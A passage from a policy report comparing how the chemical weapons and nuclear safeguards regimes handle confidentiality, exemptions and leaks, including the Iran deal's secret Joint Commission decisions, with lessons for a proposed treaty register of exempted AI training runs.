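Iran also objects when the Board publishes the reports. It argues that paragraph 5 requires the consent of the state concerned as well as a Board decision, and allows only summaries to be published. On the wording alone this is a strong argument, but a consent rule without exceptions would let a government under investigation suppress the evidence against it.

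In the gravest cases, the model agreement lets the Board share information without the state's consent. If the Board finds that the agency cannot verify that nuclear material has stayed out of weapons, it can make the reports that Article XII.C of the Statute provides for, which go to all member states, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board must give the suspected state every reasonable chance to reassure it. The Board made a non-compliance finding against Iran in June 2025. In September 2026, according to the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the United States, Britain, France and Germany introduced a draft resolution to complete the step that the Statute requires after such a finding. That was more than a year after the finding, so this route may be too slow for anything that moves faster than a nuclear programme.

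### The two defaults compared

| | OPCW | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives a state's declarations? | The secretariat, and then all other parties in redacted form | The Secretariat; the Board may receive specific details that it needs |
| Who receives findings? | The inspected party receives the inspection report, and all parties receive general reports on results | The inspected state receives its own results; the Board receives the annual report and reports on problem cases, which other member states can also read |
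| What does the public get? | General information about how the treaty is working | The Safeguards Statement, with a conclusion for each group of states |
| Who consents to release? | Normally the party concerned; the Conference or Executive Council can also decide on some releases | The Board and the states directly concerned, although Iran says the Board publishes reports without its consent |

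The two systems share information differently partly for legal reasons. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention made their promises to each other in a single treaty, so each has a claim to know whether the others are keeping them. A safeguards agreement is between one state and the IAEA, and neighbouring states are not parties to it. Inspections also start differently. A party to the chemical treaty can demand a challenge inspection, but it would find that right hard to use well without data. In the nuclear system, a government can only pass its suspicions to the IAEA, which decides what to inspect.

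The nature of the information also matters, because detailed plans of a uranium enrichment plant could help a government that received them build its own, and circulating them would work against the purpose of safeguards. Nuclear findings may also be easier to summarise. Greco noted in 1991 that the agency had to account for only three elements, uranium, plutonium and thorium, whose radioactivity makes them easier to detect, whereas the chemical treaty would cover a very large number of substances. A measured quantity with a margin of error is fairly easy to trust second-hand, but a judgment that a training run was for reading medical scans would be harder to reduce to a number.

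The OPCW's approach relies on governments to keep each other's secrets, and a leak from any of them exposes another country's factories. The IAEA has far fewer places to guard, at least for raw data, but if its Secretariat misses something or gives in to pressure, other governments have little information that would help them notice.

Greco was already worried in 1991 about whether the agency could give governments early warning, which concerned him more than its ability to keep secrets, which he thought it had done well. He believed that too strict a regime would reduce the openness that makes people believe in a treaty. That August, the Director General had reported to the Board that Iraq was violating its safeguards agreement, and the review that followed led to the Additional Protocol. The protocol gave the Secretariat much more information about each country, under stricter secrecy rules,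 but gave other governments no right to see it.

A government that doubts a safeguards conclusion about its neighbour can investigate with its own satellites and intelligence services, send the agency its findings, and press its case at the Board if it has a seat. Countries without satellites or a seat depend almost entirely on the Secretariat.

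## What do the treaties reveal about activities allowed by exception?

The closest precedents for an exemption register are the exceptions in the chemical and nuclear treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a country make small amounts of nerve agent for research and defence, provided it declares the work in detail and admits inspectors. Nuclear safeguards agreements let a country withdraw some uranium and plutonium from inspection altogether. If the uranium is fuel for a submarine, the IAEA learns little more than its quantity and composition.

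### How a country makes nerve agent legally

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts the chemicals it controls into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 includes nerve and blister agents, which have very few peaceful uses, according to the UK Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). For example, armies need sarin to test whether gas masks stop it, and one of the listed nitrogen mustards is also a cancer drug.

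Part VI of the treaty's Verification Annex, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 1 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, allows a country to make, acquire or keep Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. "Protective" means defence against chemical weapons. A country may never hold more than one tonne of these chemicals in total for those purposes, or acquire more than one tonne in a year. The limit is the same for every country. Within it, the rules depend on where the work takes place.

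| Site | Permitted purposes | Yearly production limit | Declaration and inspection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single small-scale facility, one per country | All four | The national ceiling of one tonne | Yes |
| One further facility | Protective | 10 kg | Yes |
| Other facilities | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | More than 100 g, up to 10 kg each | Yes |
| Laboratories | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Less than 100 g each | No |

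The annex also limits the equipment at the single small-scale facility. No reaction vessel there may hold more than 100 litres, the combined volume of all vessels larger than 5 litres may not exceed 500 litres, and the production line may not be set up for continuous operation. These rules presumably keep anyone from turning the site into a weapons factory at short notice. An AI treaty could similarly cap the number of chips at an exempted site. A thousand H100 chips perform about 10¹⁸ operations a second and would need 58 days for a run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Going far beyond that would take many months, during which inspectors could visit.

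Under the chemical weapons treaty, each government approves its own facilities. The OPCW does not license them, but a new facility cannot start work until the country and the OPCW have agreed how it will be inspected. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the technical body would decide what to approve. A register on the chemical model would instead list governments' decisions about their own laboratories, so the other parties would have more reason to want the details.

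### What the country declares

The government must give the secretariat a new facility's precise location and a detailed technical description at least 180 days before the facility opens. For the single small-scale facility, the description must include an inventory of equipment and diagrams. The government must also give at least 180 days' notice of later changes.

Suppose the facility plans to make 200 g of sarin next year to test filters. At least 90 days before the year begins, the government must declare the chemical, the quantity and the purpose. Within 90 days after the year ends, it must report what the facility actually made, by what method and from which listed ingredients, how much the staff used and for what, and how much was left. It must also report the largest amount in store at any time during the year, because the one-tonne ceiling applies every day and a stock below it on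 31 December could have exceeded it in June.

When one country sends a Schedule 1 chemical to another, both must notify the secretariat at least 30 days ahead, and the recipient may not pass it on to a third country. (An added clause drops the 30-day lead time for medical or diagnostic shipments of up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison.) The secretariat can then compare the two reports. The OPCW (2025) counted 29 such transfers, declared by 17 countries for 2023, and both sender and recipient had notified and declared 28 of them. Trade records for the less dangerous chemicals in Schedules 2 and 3 match far less often. Of 807 transfers above the declaration threshold, 567 showed discrepancies. Most training runs would involve only one country, but if a laboratory rented machines in another country, both governments could report the run and the secretariat could compare their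 figures.

At the single small-scale facility, inspectors check that the declared quantities are right and that the total stays within a tonne. At the other declared facilities, they also check that the quantities fit the declared purpose and that nobody has diverted the chemical. In 2024 they visited 11 of the world's 28 declared Schedule 1 facilities, or 39%, compared with 3% of the ordinary chemical plants open to inspection. The Schedule 1 visits took about 21 inspector-days each, compared with about 8 for visits to ordinary plants.

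Some of these sites are military. Britain's only small-scale facility is at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory in Porton Down, and OPCW inspectors visited it in 2025. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, they completed all five of that year's British inspections without unresolved issues.

### What the other parties and the public learn

The other parties receive these declarations in redacted form, whatever the confidentiality label. The public learns which countries file them. In October 2025, the OPCW's *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Projected Activities and Anticipated Production* (2025) named the 21 countries, of 24, that had declared their Schedule 1 plans for 2026 on time. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) added the three that filed late, Belgium, Finland and Serbia,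 and gave each of the 24 countries' filing dates. The organisation issued the equivalent note on plans for 2027 on 16 October 2026, according to the catalogue in the Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents*.

These notes don't list chemicals, quantities or sites, but they do show when a declaration is late. Serbia sent the declaration on its Schedule 1 facility for 2024 in July 2025, nearly four months after the deadline. Such a delay may do little harm for a stock of chemicals, because inspectors can still weigh what is there, but a training run might be finished in less than four months.

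The annual report adds totals, such as the 28 facilities and the 29 transfers. It gives the weight of the previous year's trade in Schedule 2 chemicals (about 9,336 tonnes) and Schedule 3 chemicals (about 569,311 tonnes), but only the number of Schedule 1 transfers. The one Schedule 1 weight it discloses is the 2.913 tonnes that countries withdrew for permitted uses while they were destroying their old weapons, and it does not break that figure down by country. So the public knows the limit for each country but not how close any country comes to it.

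A party can sometimes keep even its name out of these documents. One of the eight countries that declared chemical weapons asked the OPCW to treat its name as Highly Protected, and the OPCW still refers to it publicly as "a State Party". The notes on Schedule 1 facilities, however, name all 24 countries involved.

National law can require a government to publish more than the OPCW does. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act requires an annual report to Parliament, and the report for 2025 shows that 11 organisations held individual licences to work with Schedule 1 chemicals for pharmaceutical, medical or research purposes. Two had permission to produce the chemicals, and Britain received one shipment from abroad. The report doesn't name the organisations or give amounts. Only one British organisation a year has filed a Schedule 1 declaration since 2010, so the two licensed producers probably work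 below the 100 g limit. If so, the British government knows about them, but the OPCW would not routinely be told.

### Nuclear material too small to inspect

Nuclear exemptions, by contrast, release material from inspection. *The Agency's Safeguards System* (IAEA, 1968), the older of the two model agreements, and paragraph 37 of the 1972 model set the same limits. If a country asks, the agency must exempt up to 10 tonnes in total of natural and slightly depleted uranium, 20 tonnes of more heavily depleted uranium, 20 tonnes of thorium, and one kilogram in total of "special fissionable material" (here, plutonium and enriched uranium).

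The one-kilogram limit on exempted material is weighted. Plutonium counts at its full weight. Uranium enriched to 20% or more counts as its weight times its enrichment, so a country could exempt about 1.1 kg at 90% if it exempted nothing else. Uranium enriched to less than 20% counts as its weight times five times the square of its enrichment, which allows 80 kg at 5% (80 × 5 × 0.05² = 1). The country does not have to give a purpose. The Board of Governors may raise the limits, but only for all countries alike.

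Paragraph 36 also exempts gram quantities of nuclear material in instrument sensors, recoverable material in non-nuclear products such as alloys and ceramics, and plutonium that is more than 80% plutonium-238, an isotope used as a heat source. The older model also exempted small reactors, including those below 3 megawatts of thermal power, up to a national total of 6 megawatts. The 1972 model has no such exemption.

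Neither model requires the agency to tell other governments which countries have asked for exemptions, and the general ban on disclosing safeguards information applies here too. The secrecy does little damage because officials have almost nothing to decide. The amounts are fixed and equal, and they are small. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so one country's entire allowance is an eighth of that. (The exemptions that Iran received under the 2015 nuclear deal were a separate matter, and their secrecy did cause a dispute.)

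The lower threshold in an AI treaty would work like this rule, since Scher and colleagues would leave runs below 10²² FLOP unregulated. The rule is a poor precedent for the register, because an exempted run is by definition above the size that worried the drafters, and somebody has to judge whether its purpose justifies it.

Paragraph 38 of the 1972 model is more useful. If a country wants to process or store exempted material together with safeguarded material, the agreement must provide for safeguards to apply to the exempted material again. The equivalent risk in AI is that a laboratory trains a model under a medical exemption and later uses it as the starting point for a general model. The register's rules could end the exemption at that point, so that the host would have to declare the new training like any non-exempt run.

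### Submarine fuel

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires safeguards on material in peaceful nuclear activities, to keep that material out of nuclear explosives (IAEA safeguards glossary, 2022). A submarine's reactor is neither a peaceful use nor an explosive, so a country can fuel one without breaking its promise under the treaty. Paragraph 14 of the 1972 model safeguards agreement sets out how the fuel leaves safeguards.

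The country first informs the agency of the activity. It must make clear that the activity does not conflict with any promise, such as one made to a foreign supplier, to use the material only for peaceful purposes. It must also make clear that nobody will use the material for nuclear weapons while it is outside safeguards. The country and the agency then make an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. While the arrangement lasts, the country keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the unsafeguarded material and of any exports. Safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

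The agency must give its agreement as promptly as possible, and that agreement covers only such matters as timing, procedure and reporting. It may not involve "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". The inspectors would not learn how the reactor works or how the navy uses it.

The amount of material alone is weak evidence of how it was used. Suppose a submarine's fuel contains 400 kg of uranium-235 when it leaves safeguards and 300 kg when it returns decades later. The reactor may well have consumed the other 100 kg, but to confirm this, inspectors would need operating records or measurements of the spent fuel, which a navy would probably regard as secret.

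The text does not specify where the military activity begins. Safeguards lapse "only while the nuclear material is in such an activity", which on a narrow reading means that the enrichment plant and perhaps the fuel factory stay under inspection. But the design of naval fuel is also a military secret, so a country has a reason to argue that the activity starts at the factory. The text also requires the agreement of "the Agency" without specifying whether that means the Secretariat or the Board, which determines whether the 35 governments on the Board get to examine the arrangement before it takes effect.

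No country appears to have completed a paragraph 14 arrangement in the half-century since the IAEA published the model. Australia and Brazil are the most likely to be first. Australia plans to operate nuclear-powered submarines under AUKUS, its 2021 partnership with the United States and Britain, and expects to receive reactors with the fuel already sealed inside. Brazil is developing its own submarine and enriches its own uranium, so defining where the military activity begins matters more there. Brazil is covered by a 1991 agreement between Argentina, Brazil, their joint accounting agency and the IAEA, which has its own article on submarine propulsion. Both countries have held talks with the IAEA since the early 2020s. The IAEA's restricted report on 2025 still covered such talks, so both arrangements were probably unfinished at the end of that year.

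### What each model would mean for a training run

The chemical rules would suit a civilian exempted run fairly well. For a run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a system that reads medical scans, the host government would approve the laboratory, describe the site to the secretariat six months before it opened, and declare the run's purpose and planned size. Inspectors would check whether the computation matched the declaration and fitted the purpose. The other parties would receive a redacted declaration, while the public would learn only that the host country had an exempted site.

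The yearly calendar would suit training runs badly, though. A laboratory that decided in February to start a run in April could not have included it in a forecast due the previous October. If the run ended in June, the report would be due at the end of March, nine months later. The rule for transfers, which requires notice at least 30 days before each one, is a better template, and an AI treaty could require longer notice for bigger runs.

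If a military run followed paragraph 14, the host would report the total computation and promise not to build anything the treaty forbids, and the secretariat would have no right to learn what the model was for. This would be much weaker than the same arrangement for submarine fuel, because uranium that returns from a submarine can go back under safeguards, where inspectors can measure it. Computation leaves nothing to return, and inspectors could not tell from the total whether the system analyses satellite images or is a general-purpose agent, so the other parties would be relying on the host's promise.

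Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments sometimes let foreign inspectors into defence laboratories that do protective work. But those governments had already given up chemical weapons, the method for making sarin has long been known, and a working gas mask gives little advantage in attack. A military AI model might itself provide an advantage, as a submarine does, so its owner would probably ask for something closer to paragraph 14 of the standard nuclear safeguards agreement.

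The countries involved would be different too. Paragraph 14 was written for countries that had renounced nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers, whose safeguards are voluntary, can fuel their submarines without asking the agency. Under an AI halt, two of those five, the United States and China, would be the most likely to want military exemptions. A government might try to justify a military run under the draft treaty's open-ended exemption for other activities deemed safe.

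If the parties did allow military runs, they could also cap them, as the chemical treaty caps some production for protective purposes. Outside its single small-scale facility, a country may make Schedule 1 chemicals for those purposes at only one site, and no more than 10 kg a year. A cap on military training would limit the damage from a false promise, but only if the parties set it below the amount of computation they believed could produce a dangerous model.

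## What happened when exemptions under the Iran nuclear deal were kept secret?

Anyone can read the terms of the exceptions in the chemical and nuclear treaties, even where a country's use of them is confidential. In the weeks before the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran took effect, however, the participating governments privately agreed to exempt certain uranium from one of its published limits and certain equipment from another. They kept these decisions confidential until unnamed officials described them to a Washington research institute, which published a report in September 2016. The participants released the texts that December.

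### The deal and its commission

Iran agreed in Vienna on 14 July 2015 to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The other participants in the deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), were China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union's foreign policy chief. The UN Security Council endorsed the deal six days later in *Resolution 2231 (2015)* and attached the full text, so the public could see what Iran had promised.

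For 15 years, Iran could hold no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, at an enrichment of 3.67% or less. That much gas contains about 203 kg of uranium. Uranium in other chemical forms counted towards the limit by equivalent weight. Iran also had to keep its stock of heavy water, which some plutonium-producing reactors need, to 130 tonnes and export the rest. Large hot cells (shielded chambers for handling radioactive material) can be used to extract plutonium from spent fuel, so Iran needed special approval to operate any larger than 6 cubic metres. Sanctions relief began on "Implementation Day", 16 January 2016, once the IAEA had confirmed that Iran had taken the agreed steps.

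A Joint Commission, with a representative of each participant, oversaw the deal. *JCPOA Annex IV*, published by the European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, sets out the commission's rules and lists 16 functions. Some are specific, such as approving larger hot cells at Iran's request. The last is a general power to give guidance on other matters that may arise in carrying out the deal.

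Paragraph 3.4 of the annex makes the commission's work confidential to the participants and any observers unless the commission decides otherwise. The commission normally decided by consensus, so a single participant could block publication. The paragraph applies the same rule to the commission's discussions and its decisions. Diplomats have an obvious reason to keep their bargaining confidential, but the reason for keeping the resulting decisions confidential is less obvious.

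### What the commission approved

On 6 January 2016 the commission decided that low-enriched uranium in solid, liquid and sludge waste would not count towards the 300 kg if it was "unrecoverable". The same applied to equivalent waste that Iran produced later. The decision appears in the IAEA's *Communication datée du 21 décembre 2016 envoyée à l'Agence* (2017), the French edition of the circular that eventually made it public. In return, Iran was barred for 15 years from building or running any installation capable of recovering uranium from such waste, and it had to store the waste under IAEA safeguards. The decision does not state how much uranium the waste contained or limit the amount.

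It also covers some uranium enriched to nearly 20%, which is much closer to weapons grade. Contamination left in laboratories did not count. Iran had to flush the equipment that had processed near-20% material with depleted uranium, to dilute the residue to 3.67% or less, after which the residue did not count either. Iran could keep laboratory standards and samples containing up to 6 kg of uranium enriched to 5% and up to 1 kg enriched to nearly 20%.

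On 14 January the Joint Commission (2016) let Iran keep operating 19 oversized cells, subject to IAEA verification of their use. Five are described as hot cells and 14 as shielded cells. All were for industrial or medical isotopes, and the hot cells were also for some inspection of irradiated material.

| Site | Cells | Volume of each |
|---|---|---|
| Tehran Research Reactor | 2, separate | 16 m³ |
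| Tehran radio-medicine complex | 3, interconnected | 47 m³ |
| Tehran radio-medicine complex | 6, interconnected | 11.5 m³ |
| Karaj radio-medicine complex | 8, interconnected | 9 m³ |

The limit of 6 cubic metres applied to the total volume of interconnected cells, so the three largest counted as about 140 cubic metres, 23 times the limit.

In a separate decision dated the same day, the Joint Commission (2016) approved Iran's plan for its surplus heavy water. Before Implementation Day, Iran would send everything above 130 tonnes abroad, where it would stay under IAEA verification until buyers took it. The deal had envisaged exports to buyers, but the decision let Iran meet the limit by sending unsold heavy water out of the country.

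An earlier decision, from 24 December 2015, let Iran send partly made reactor fuel abroad and get it back in batches of no more than 5 kg of uranium oxide. The IAEA had to verify that Iran had turned each batch into finished fuel or targets before the next one arrived.

### From a confidential notice to a public circular

Albright and Stricker (2016) disclosed the main exemptions on 1 September in *JCPOA Exemptions Revealed*. Several officials from governments involved in the negotiations had given them the information, according to the Reuters story *U.S., others agreed to 'secret' exemptions for Iran after nuclear deal* (Landay, 2016). David Albright, a physicist and former IAEA inspector, heads the Institute for Science and International Security, which had taken no position on whether governments should implement the deal.

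Albright and Stricker reported that the Obama administration had told the US Congress about the key decisions in confidence on Implementation Day, after the commission had already made them. Senator Bob Menendez, a leading critic of the deal on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, told Reuters that he had not known of the exemptions or received any briefing on them, according to The Forward's *U.S. Made 'Secret' Concessions To Secure Iran Nuclear Deal*. The White House maintained that it had briefed Congress "frequently and comprehensively". Both accounts could be true, since confidential papers can reach Congress without a particular senator reading them. But if a senior member of the responsible committee did not know about the exemptions, the notice did little to support oversight.

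The White House attacked the report in general terms. An official called it an attempt by critics of the deal to undermine the agreement with "misinformation and distortions", and objected to the word "secret" because the commission's existence and meetings were public, according to The Jerusalem Post's *White House slams report of secret Iran deal exemptions* (2016). Press secretary Josh Earnest rejected the report's central claim before he had finished reading it, UPI (2016) reported, and said that international experts had verified Iran's compliance.

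In the fullest exchange, recorded in the State Department's *Daily Press Briefing* (2016), the spokesman John Kirby insisted that Iran had never held more than 300 kg of "usable" low-enriched uranium. Reporters read him the clause that sets the limit, which does not contain the word "usable". They repeatedly asked whether the commission had granted exemptions. He answered that there had been no "loosening" and no "exceptions" that would let Iran keep excess material it could use to make a bomb, but he would not address "exemptions", because the commission's work was confidential and he was not privy to it.

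The participants ended the secrecy in December 2016. On 23 December the IAEA sent all member states eight commission documents for information, in INFCIRC/907, *Communication dated 21 December 2016 to the Agency* (2016). The EU's covering letter described them as clarifications that all the participants had endorsed. Iran's Foreign Ministry also posted seven documents on its website on 23 December, according to IRNA's *Iran publishes Joint Commission of the JCPOA resolutions* (2016).

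The September report stands up well against the texts, though some of its claims still rest on the unnamed officials alone.

| | Report, from unnamed officials | Published decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium in waste | Outside the limit, amount unknown | The same, including future waste; no amount |
| Near-20% uranium | Laboratory contamination outside the limit | The same, plus diluted residue in equipment, and laboratory standards |
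| Oversized cells | 19 at four locations | 19, in four groups at three named sites, with IAEA verification |
| Surplus heavy water | Unsold in Oman, under Iran's control | Abroad until sold, under IAEA verification; no mention of Oman or of who controls it |
| Would Iran have complied on time without the decisions? | Not fully, according to one senior official | Not with the cells as they were; impossible to tell for uranium |

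One official's claim that the uranium in waste would have put Iran over the 300 kg limit is plausible but remains unproven. In *In Response to Reactions over our JCPOA Exemptions Paper*, Albright and Stricker reported a former IAEA official's estimate, which they considered preliminary, that the waste could hold more than 100 kg of low-enriched uranium. That would have been at least a third of Iran's allowance.

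### Were the exemptions reasonable?

In the commission's defense, the deal let it approve larger cells. The Arms Control Association's *Iran Continues to Comply with the Nuclear Deal* argued that neither the cells nor the waste threatened the deal's main purpose of keeping Iran at least a year away from having enough nuclear material for a warhead. Iran could not legally separate plutonium in any cell, and inspectors would quickly notice an attempt to extract uranium from waste. The Wisconsin Project's *The Real Problem with Iran's Nuclear Exemptions Is Secrecy* also said the uranium exemptions looked minor, since nobody can feed waste into a centrifuge. The group, which campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, was more worried about the heavy water, because Iran might store other surplus material abroad in the same way.

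Critics thought the deal's overseers were loosening it in secret. Patrick Clawson of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, a research organisation, noted in *Obama Team Makes Defensible Actions on Iran Look Suspicious* (2016) that every known commission decision favoured Iran. He worried that Iran could never violate the deal if the other governments waived each violation in advance. He also thought the 19 cells were far bigger than making medical isotopes required. Albright and Stricker feared the exemptions would set a precedent, because by July 2016 a working group was already considering one for another 100 to 200 kg of low-enriched uranium left inside a disused powder plant.

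They disagreed with the commission most sharply about the word "unrecoverable". They argued that separating uranium from such waste is typically straightforward, and that a government rushing to build a bomb might think it worthwhile. After the texts came out, Albright told Lifhits (2016), in *U.N. Agency Publishes Secret Iran Deal Docs On Exemptions Obama Admin Dismissed*, that the exemption rested on a promise not to build a plant to recover the uranium, which Iran would probably build only in secret. This is a good objection to calling the uranium "unrecoverable", but the decision also required Iran to keep the waste under safeguards, so a secret plant would still have needed waste that inspectors were monitoring. On balance the exemptions look defensible. Their one real flaw is that the commission set no limit on the uranium in the waste, so outsiders cannot confirm that the amount was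 small.

### What the secrecy cost

Secrecy probably did the deal more harm than the exemptions did. Kirby's best answer would have been that Iran had accepted a 15-year ban on recovery plants and that the IAEA was checking the cells, but he could not give it because those conditions were as confidential as the exemptions. His word "usable" resembled "unrecoverable" in the decision, but listeners who had never seen the decision thought he was making up a rule at the podium. In *More Information Is Needed to Evaluate Implementation of the Iran Nuclear Deal*, Bauer and Clawson (2017) wrote that the concessions might be minor and justifiable, but that keeping them secret made them look suspicious.

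The secrecy also undermined true statements. In September 2016 the IAEA reported that Iran's stockpile was below 300 kg, which was true under the commission's definition, but readers of the report could not know that the definition had changed. Bauer and Clawson noted that the agency had also stopped publishing the size of the stockpile, so nobody outside could check the calculation.

An AI register could have the same problem over what counts as training. Suppose a laboratory uses 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, including 0.4 × 10²⁴ on attempts that crash. If the treaty's technical body privately agrees to ignore the crashed attempts, the run counts as 0.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the 10²⁴ limit proposed by Scher and colleagues. It would then need no exemption and might never appear on the register. Other governments would have reason to object when they found out, even if the ruling was sensible.

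The Arms Control Association found the secrecy unsurprising given the sensitivity of the information, although it thought more openness could have helped public confidence. Albright and Stricker reported another argument for secrecy, that Iran might leave the deal if the exemptions became public. Iran did not leave in December, and even published the texts itself. But by then it had had almost a year of sanctions relief, so this is weak evidence that it would have accepted publication in January.

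It is also hard to say how far the leak caused the release. Two officials from one of the participating powers told the Associated Press that the release was meant to show unity in the face of criticism, according to Asharq Al-Awsat, an Arabic newspaper based in London. Donald Trump, who opposed the deal, had won the US presidency in November, and Lifhits mentioned reports that his team intended to publish the documents anyway. Albright believed that the Obama administration would have kept them secret if his institute had not reported on them. The leak made the decisions a public issue, at least, and the election may have set the date. (The United States left the deal in 2018, but it would be a stretch to blame these exemptions for that.)

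Publication did change how the participants handled the next exemption. On 10 January 2017 the Joint Commission (2017) decided that uranium stuck in the powder plant's equipment would not count towards the 300 kg limit once Iran had treated it by an agreed process. Karimov (2017) reported for the news agency Trend that Iran's deputy foreign minister, Abbas Araqchi, announced the outcome almost immediately and said it would let Iran enrich more. The IAEA circulated the text on 12 January, so outside specialists could argue about the wording instead of whether a decision existed. The process involved mixing depleted uranium with the enriched uranium in the equipment, and the Institute for Science and International Security pointed out in its *Comment on New Joint Commission Decision to Address Iran's Hold Up Material* that some of the enriched uranium might still be recoverable.

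All eight documents released in December originally dated from before Implementation Day. Bauer and Clawson wrote that, according to informed observers, the commission had made many other decisions that remained unpublished. Its confidentiality rule had not changed, so any further release still needed every participant's agreement, including Iran's.

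## How has the OPCW handled leaks?

The OPCW responded to its best-known leak by investigating two of its former inspectors, whereas the governments in the Iran deal responded to a leak by publishing the texts. In May 2019 an internal OPCW document about a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria, appeared on a website. Seven months after opening an investigation, the OPCW concluded that both men had broken its confidentiality rules, but it could not show who had sent the document to the site. People still argue about the case, mostly over whether the document was right, which the investigators did not examine.

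### What counts as a breach

Part D of the treaty's Confidentiality Annex makes the Director-General responsible for dealing with breaches, and Part IX of the OPCW policy sets out the steps. A breach of confidentiality is any unauthorised disclosure of OPCW information, whatever the intention or the consequences. The policy also covers people who ignore the handling rules in a way that creates a clear risk of disclosure, such as an inspector who leaves a folder of process diagrams on a train, even if nobody opens it.

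The Director-General must open an investigation if facts support a reasonable belief that a staff member, an outside contractor or an official of a member state has violated the rules. The Director-General must also look into any allegation from a party. The allegation should, if possible, specify the information involved, the time and place of the breach, and the likely damage. Here too, a company that suspects a leak has to go through its government or hope the Director-General acts on its evidence.

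The Director-General can close a case at the preliminary review if the evidence, even if true, would not convince a reasonable person. Otherwise, if the breach affects a party's interests, the Director-General tells the Executive Council that an inquiry is under way, and gives details only if that party agrees. A suspect who still works for the OPCW can lose file access, duties or pay until the inquiry ends. The OPCW notifies the suspect by registered letter, giving reasons and any means of appeal.

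Investigators may interview staff, examine records and consult the governments and companies concerned. They can also ask a government how it handled a document, and the annex requires the government to name the people who received it. Staff must answer factual questions, but the investigators may not use coercion and, unlike police, cannot search a home or seize a phone.

The Director-General writes the final report in two versions. The full version goes only to those directly involved, including any accused staff and the party that complained. Any other party may ask for the second, which leaves out the confidential material, and the Director-General summarises it in an annual report to the Conference. If the investigation takes more than three months, the Director-General should send a progress report to everyone entitled to the full version except the suspects. If the investigators find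 no breach, the report should clear the accused.

### Who can be punished, and who pays

The penalties depend on who was responsible.

| Who appears responsible | What can follow |
|---|---|
| A serving member of staff | Discipline under the staff rules, with a right of appeal |
| A former member of staff | Written censure, a ban on working for the OPCW again, or loss of financial entitlements |
| A person or company in a member state | Legal action by that state |
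| A member state or one of its officials | The state must explain how it handled the information and take legal action; the Director-General may ask the Executive Council to do more |
| A person in a country outside the treaty | With the Council's or Conference's authority, the Director-General may encourage that country to act |

OPCW staff face most of the risk of being penalised for a leak. Their secrecy agreements forbid them to use or disclose confidential information without the Director-General's specific authorisation. These agreements stay in force after they leave the organisation. A government that leaks another country's declaration mostly has to answer questions, and it may have a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council, which decides what happens next.

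Staff normally have immunity from national courts for what they do in their jobs. The Director-General can waive it for a serious breach if the investigation has found an individual responsible and the breach has caused damage. The case then needs a court with jurisdiction. The policy leaves the countries involved to work out whose law applies in each case, for example if a Brazilian inspector living in Austria sold an Indian firm's production method to a buyer in Singapore.

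Under paragraph 22 of the annex, the organisation is not liable for breaches by its staff. The Indian firm could perhaps sue the inspector, who probably could not cover the loss, but it could not recover anything from the OPCW. The policy does not require governments to pay compensation either. Chemical companies have operated under this arrangement since 1997. An AI laboratory whose training code had cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop might press its government much harder for a different one.

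### A commission without a case

Under the annex, a dispute between a party and the OPCW over a breach goes to the Commission for the Settlement of Disputes Related to Confidentiality (the Confidentiality Commission). Two parties can also choose to bring a dispute between them to the Commission, and the Conference can refer other confidentiality disputes to it. Nobody else can start a case, so a company cannot, and neither can an inspector who considers a finding unfair.

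The Confidentiality Commission has 20 members, four from each of the OPCW's five regional groups, who serve as individuals and not as government representatives. They include diplomats, technical specialists and experts in international law. Under the *Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* (2013), members sign secrecy agreements and serve two-year terms, up to three in a row. Hearings are private. A party that brings a case must describe the alleged failure to protect information, how the OPCW or another party came to hold that information, and the actual or possible damage.

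The Commission tries mediation first. If that fails, it writes a report with nonbinding recommendations. It can make a binding decision only when two parties in dispute have both agreed to arbitration, so a party that blames the secretariat for a leak cannot get a binding judgment from the Commission.

According to the OPCW (2016), nobody had asked the Commission to settle a dispute in the 19 years between its creation and May 2016. Its members met in The Hague that month for the eighteenth time and practised on an invented case. There is still no sign of a real one. The Conference took another decision on the operating procedures in 2022, so some details of the 2013 text may have changed.

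The OPCW's *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025) shows how little attention confidentiality now receives. The Conference noted the report of the Confidentiality Commission's twenty-seventh meeting, dated 31 October 2025, and welcomed new members from Britain, Morocco and Iran, whose terms run until April 2027. It also noted the Director-General's report on how the secretariat handled confidential information in 2024. The record lists no government as having spoken on either report, but it names 13 that spoke about emerging technologies such as AI.

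The policy requires the Director-General to estimate in these annual reports how many confidential items the secretariat received, produced and sent out, and to report any losses, alleged breaches and investigations. In 2024 the Deputy Director-General told the Commission that the reports covered all action to protect the information, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2024). The reports would have given governments an opportunity to ask about leaks every year.

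The lack of cases is hard to interpret. Governments and the secretariat may rarely leak, governments may prefer to settle such matters in private, or victims may not find out. A chemical firm that loses a contract to a competitor with a similar process will probably suspect a former employee before an OPCW inspector who visited for two days. Nobody has tested the Commission, so an AI treaty could borrow its design but could not learn from its use.

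### The Douma document

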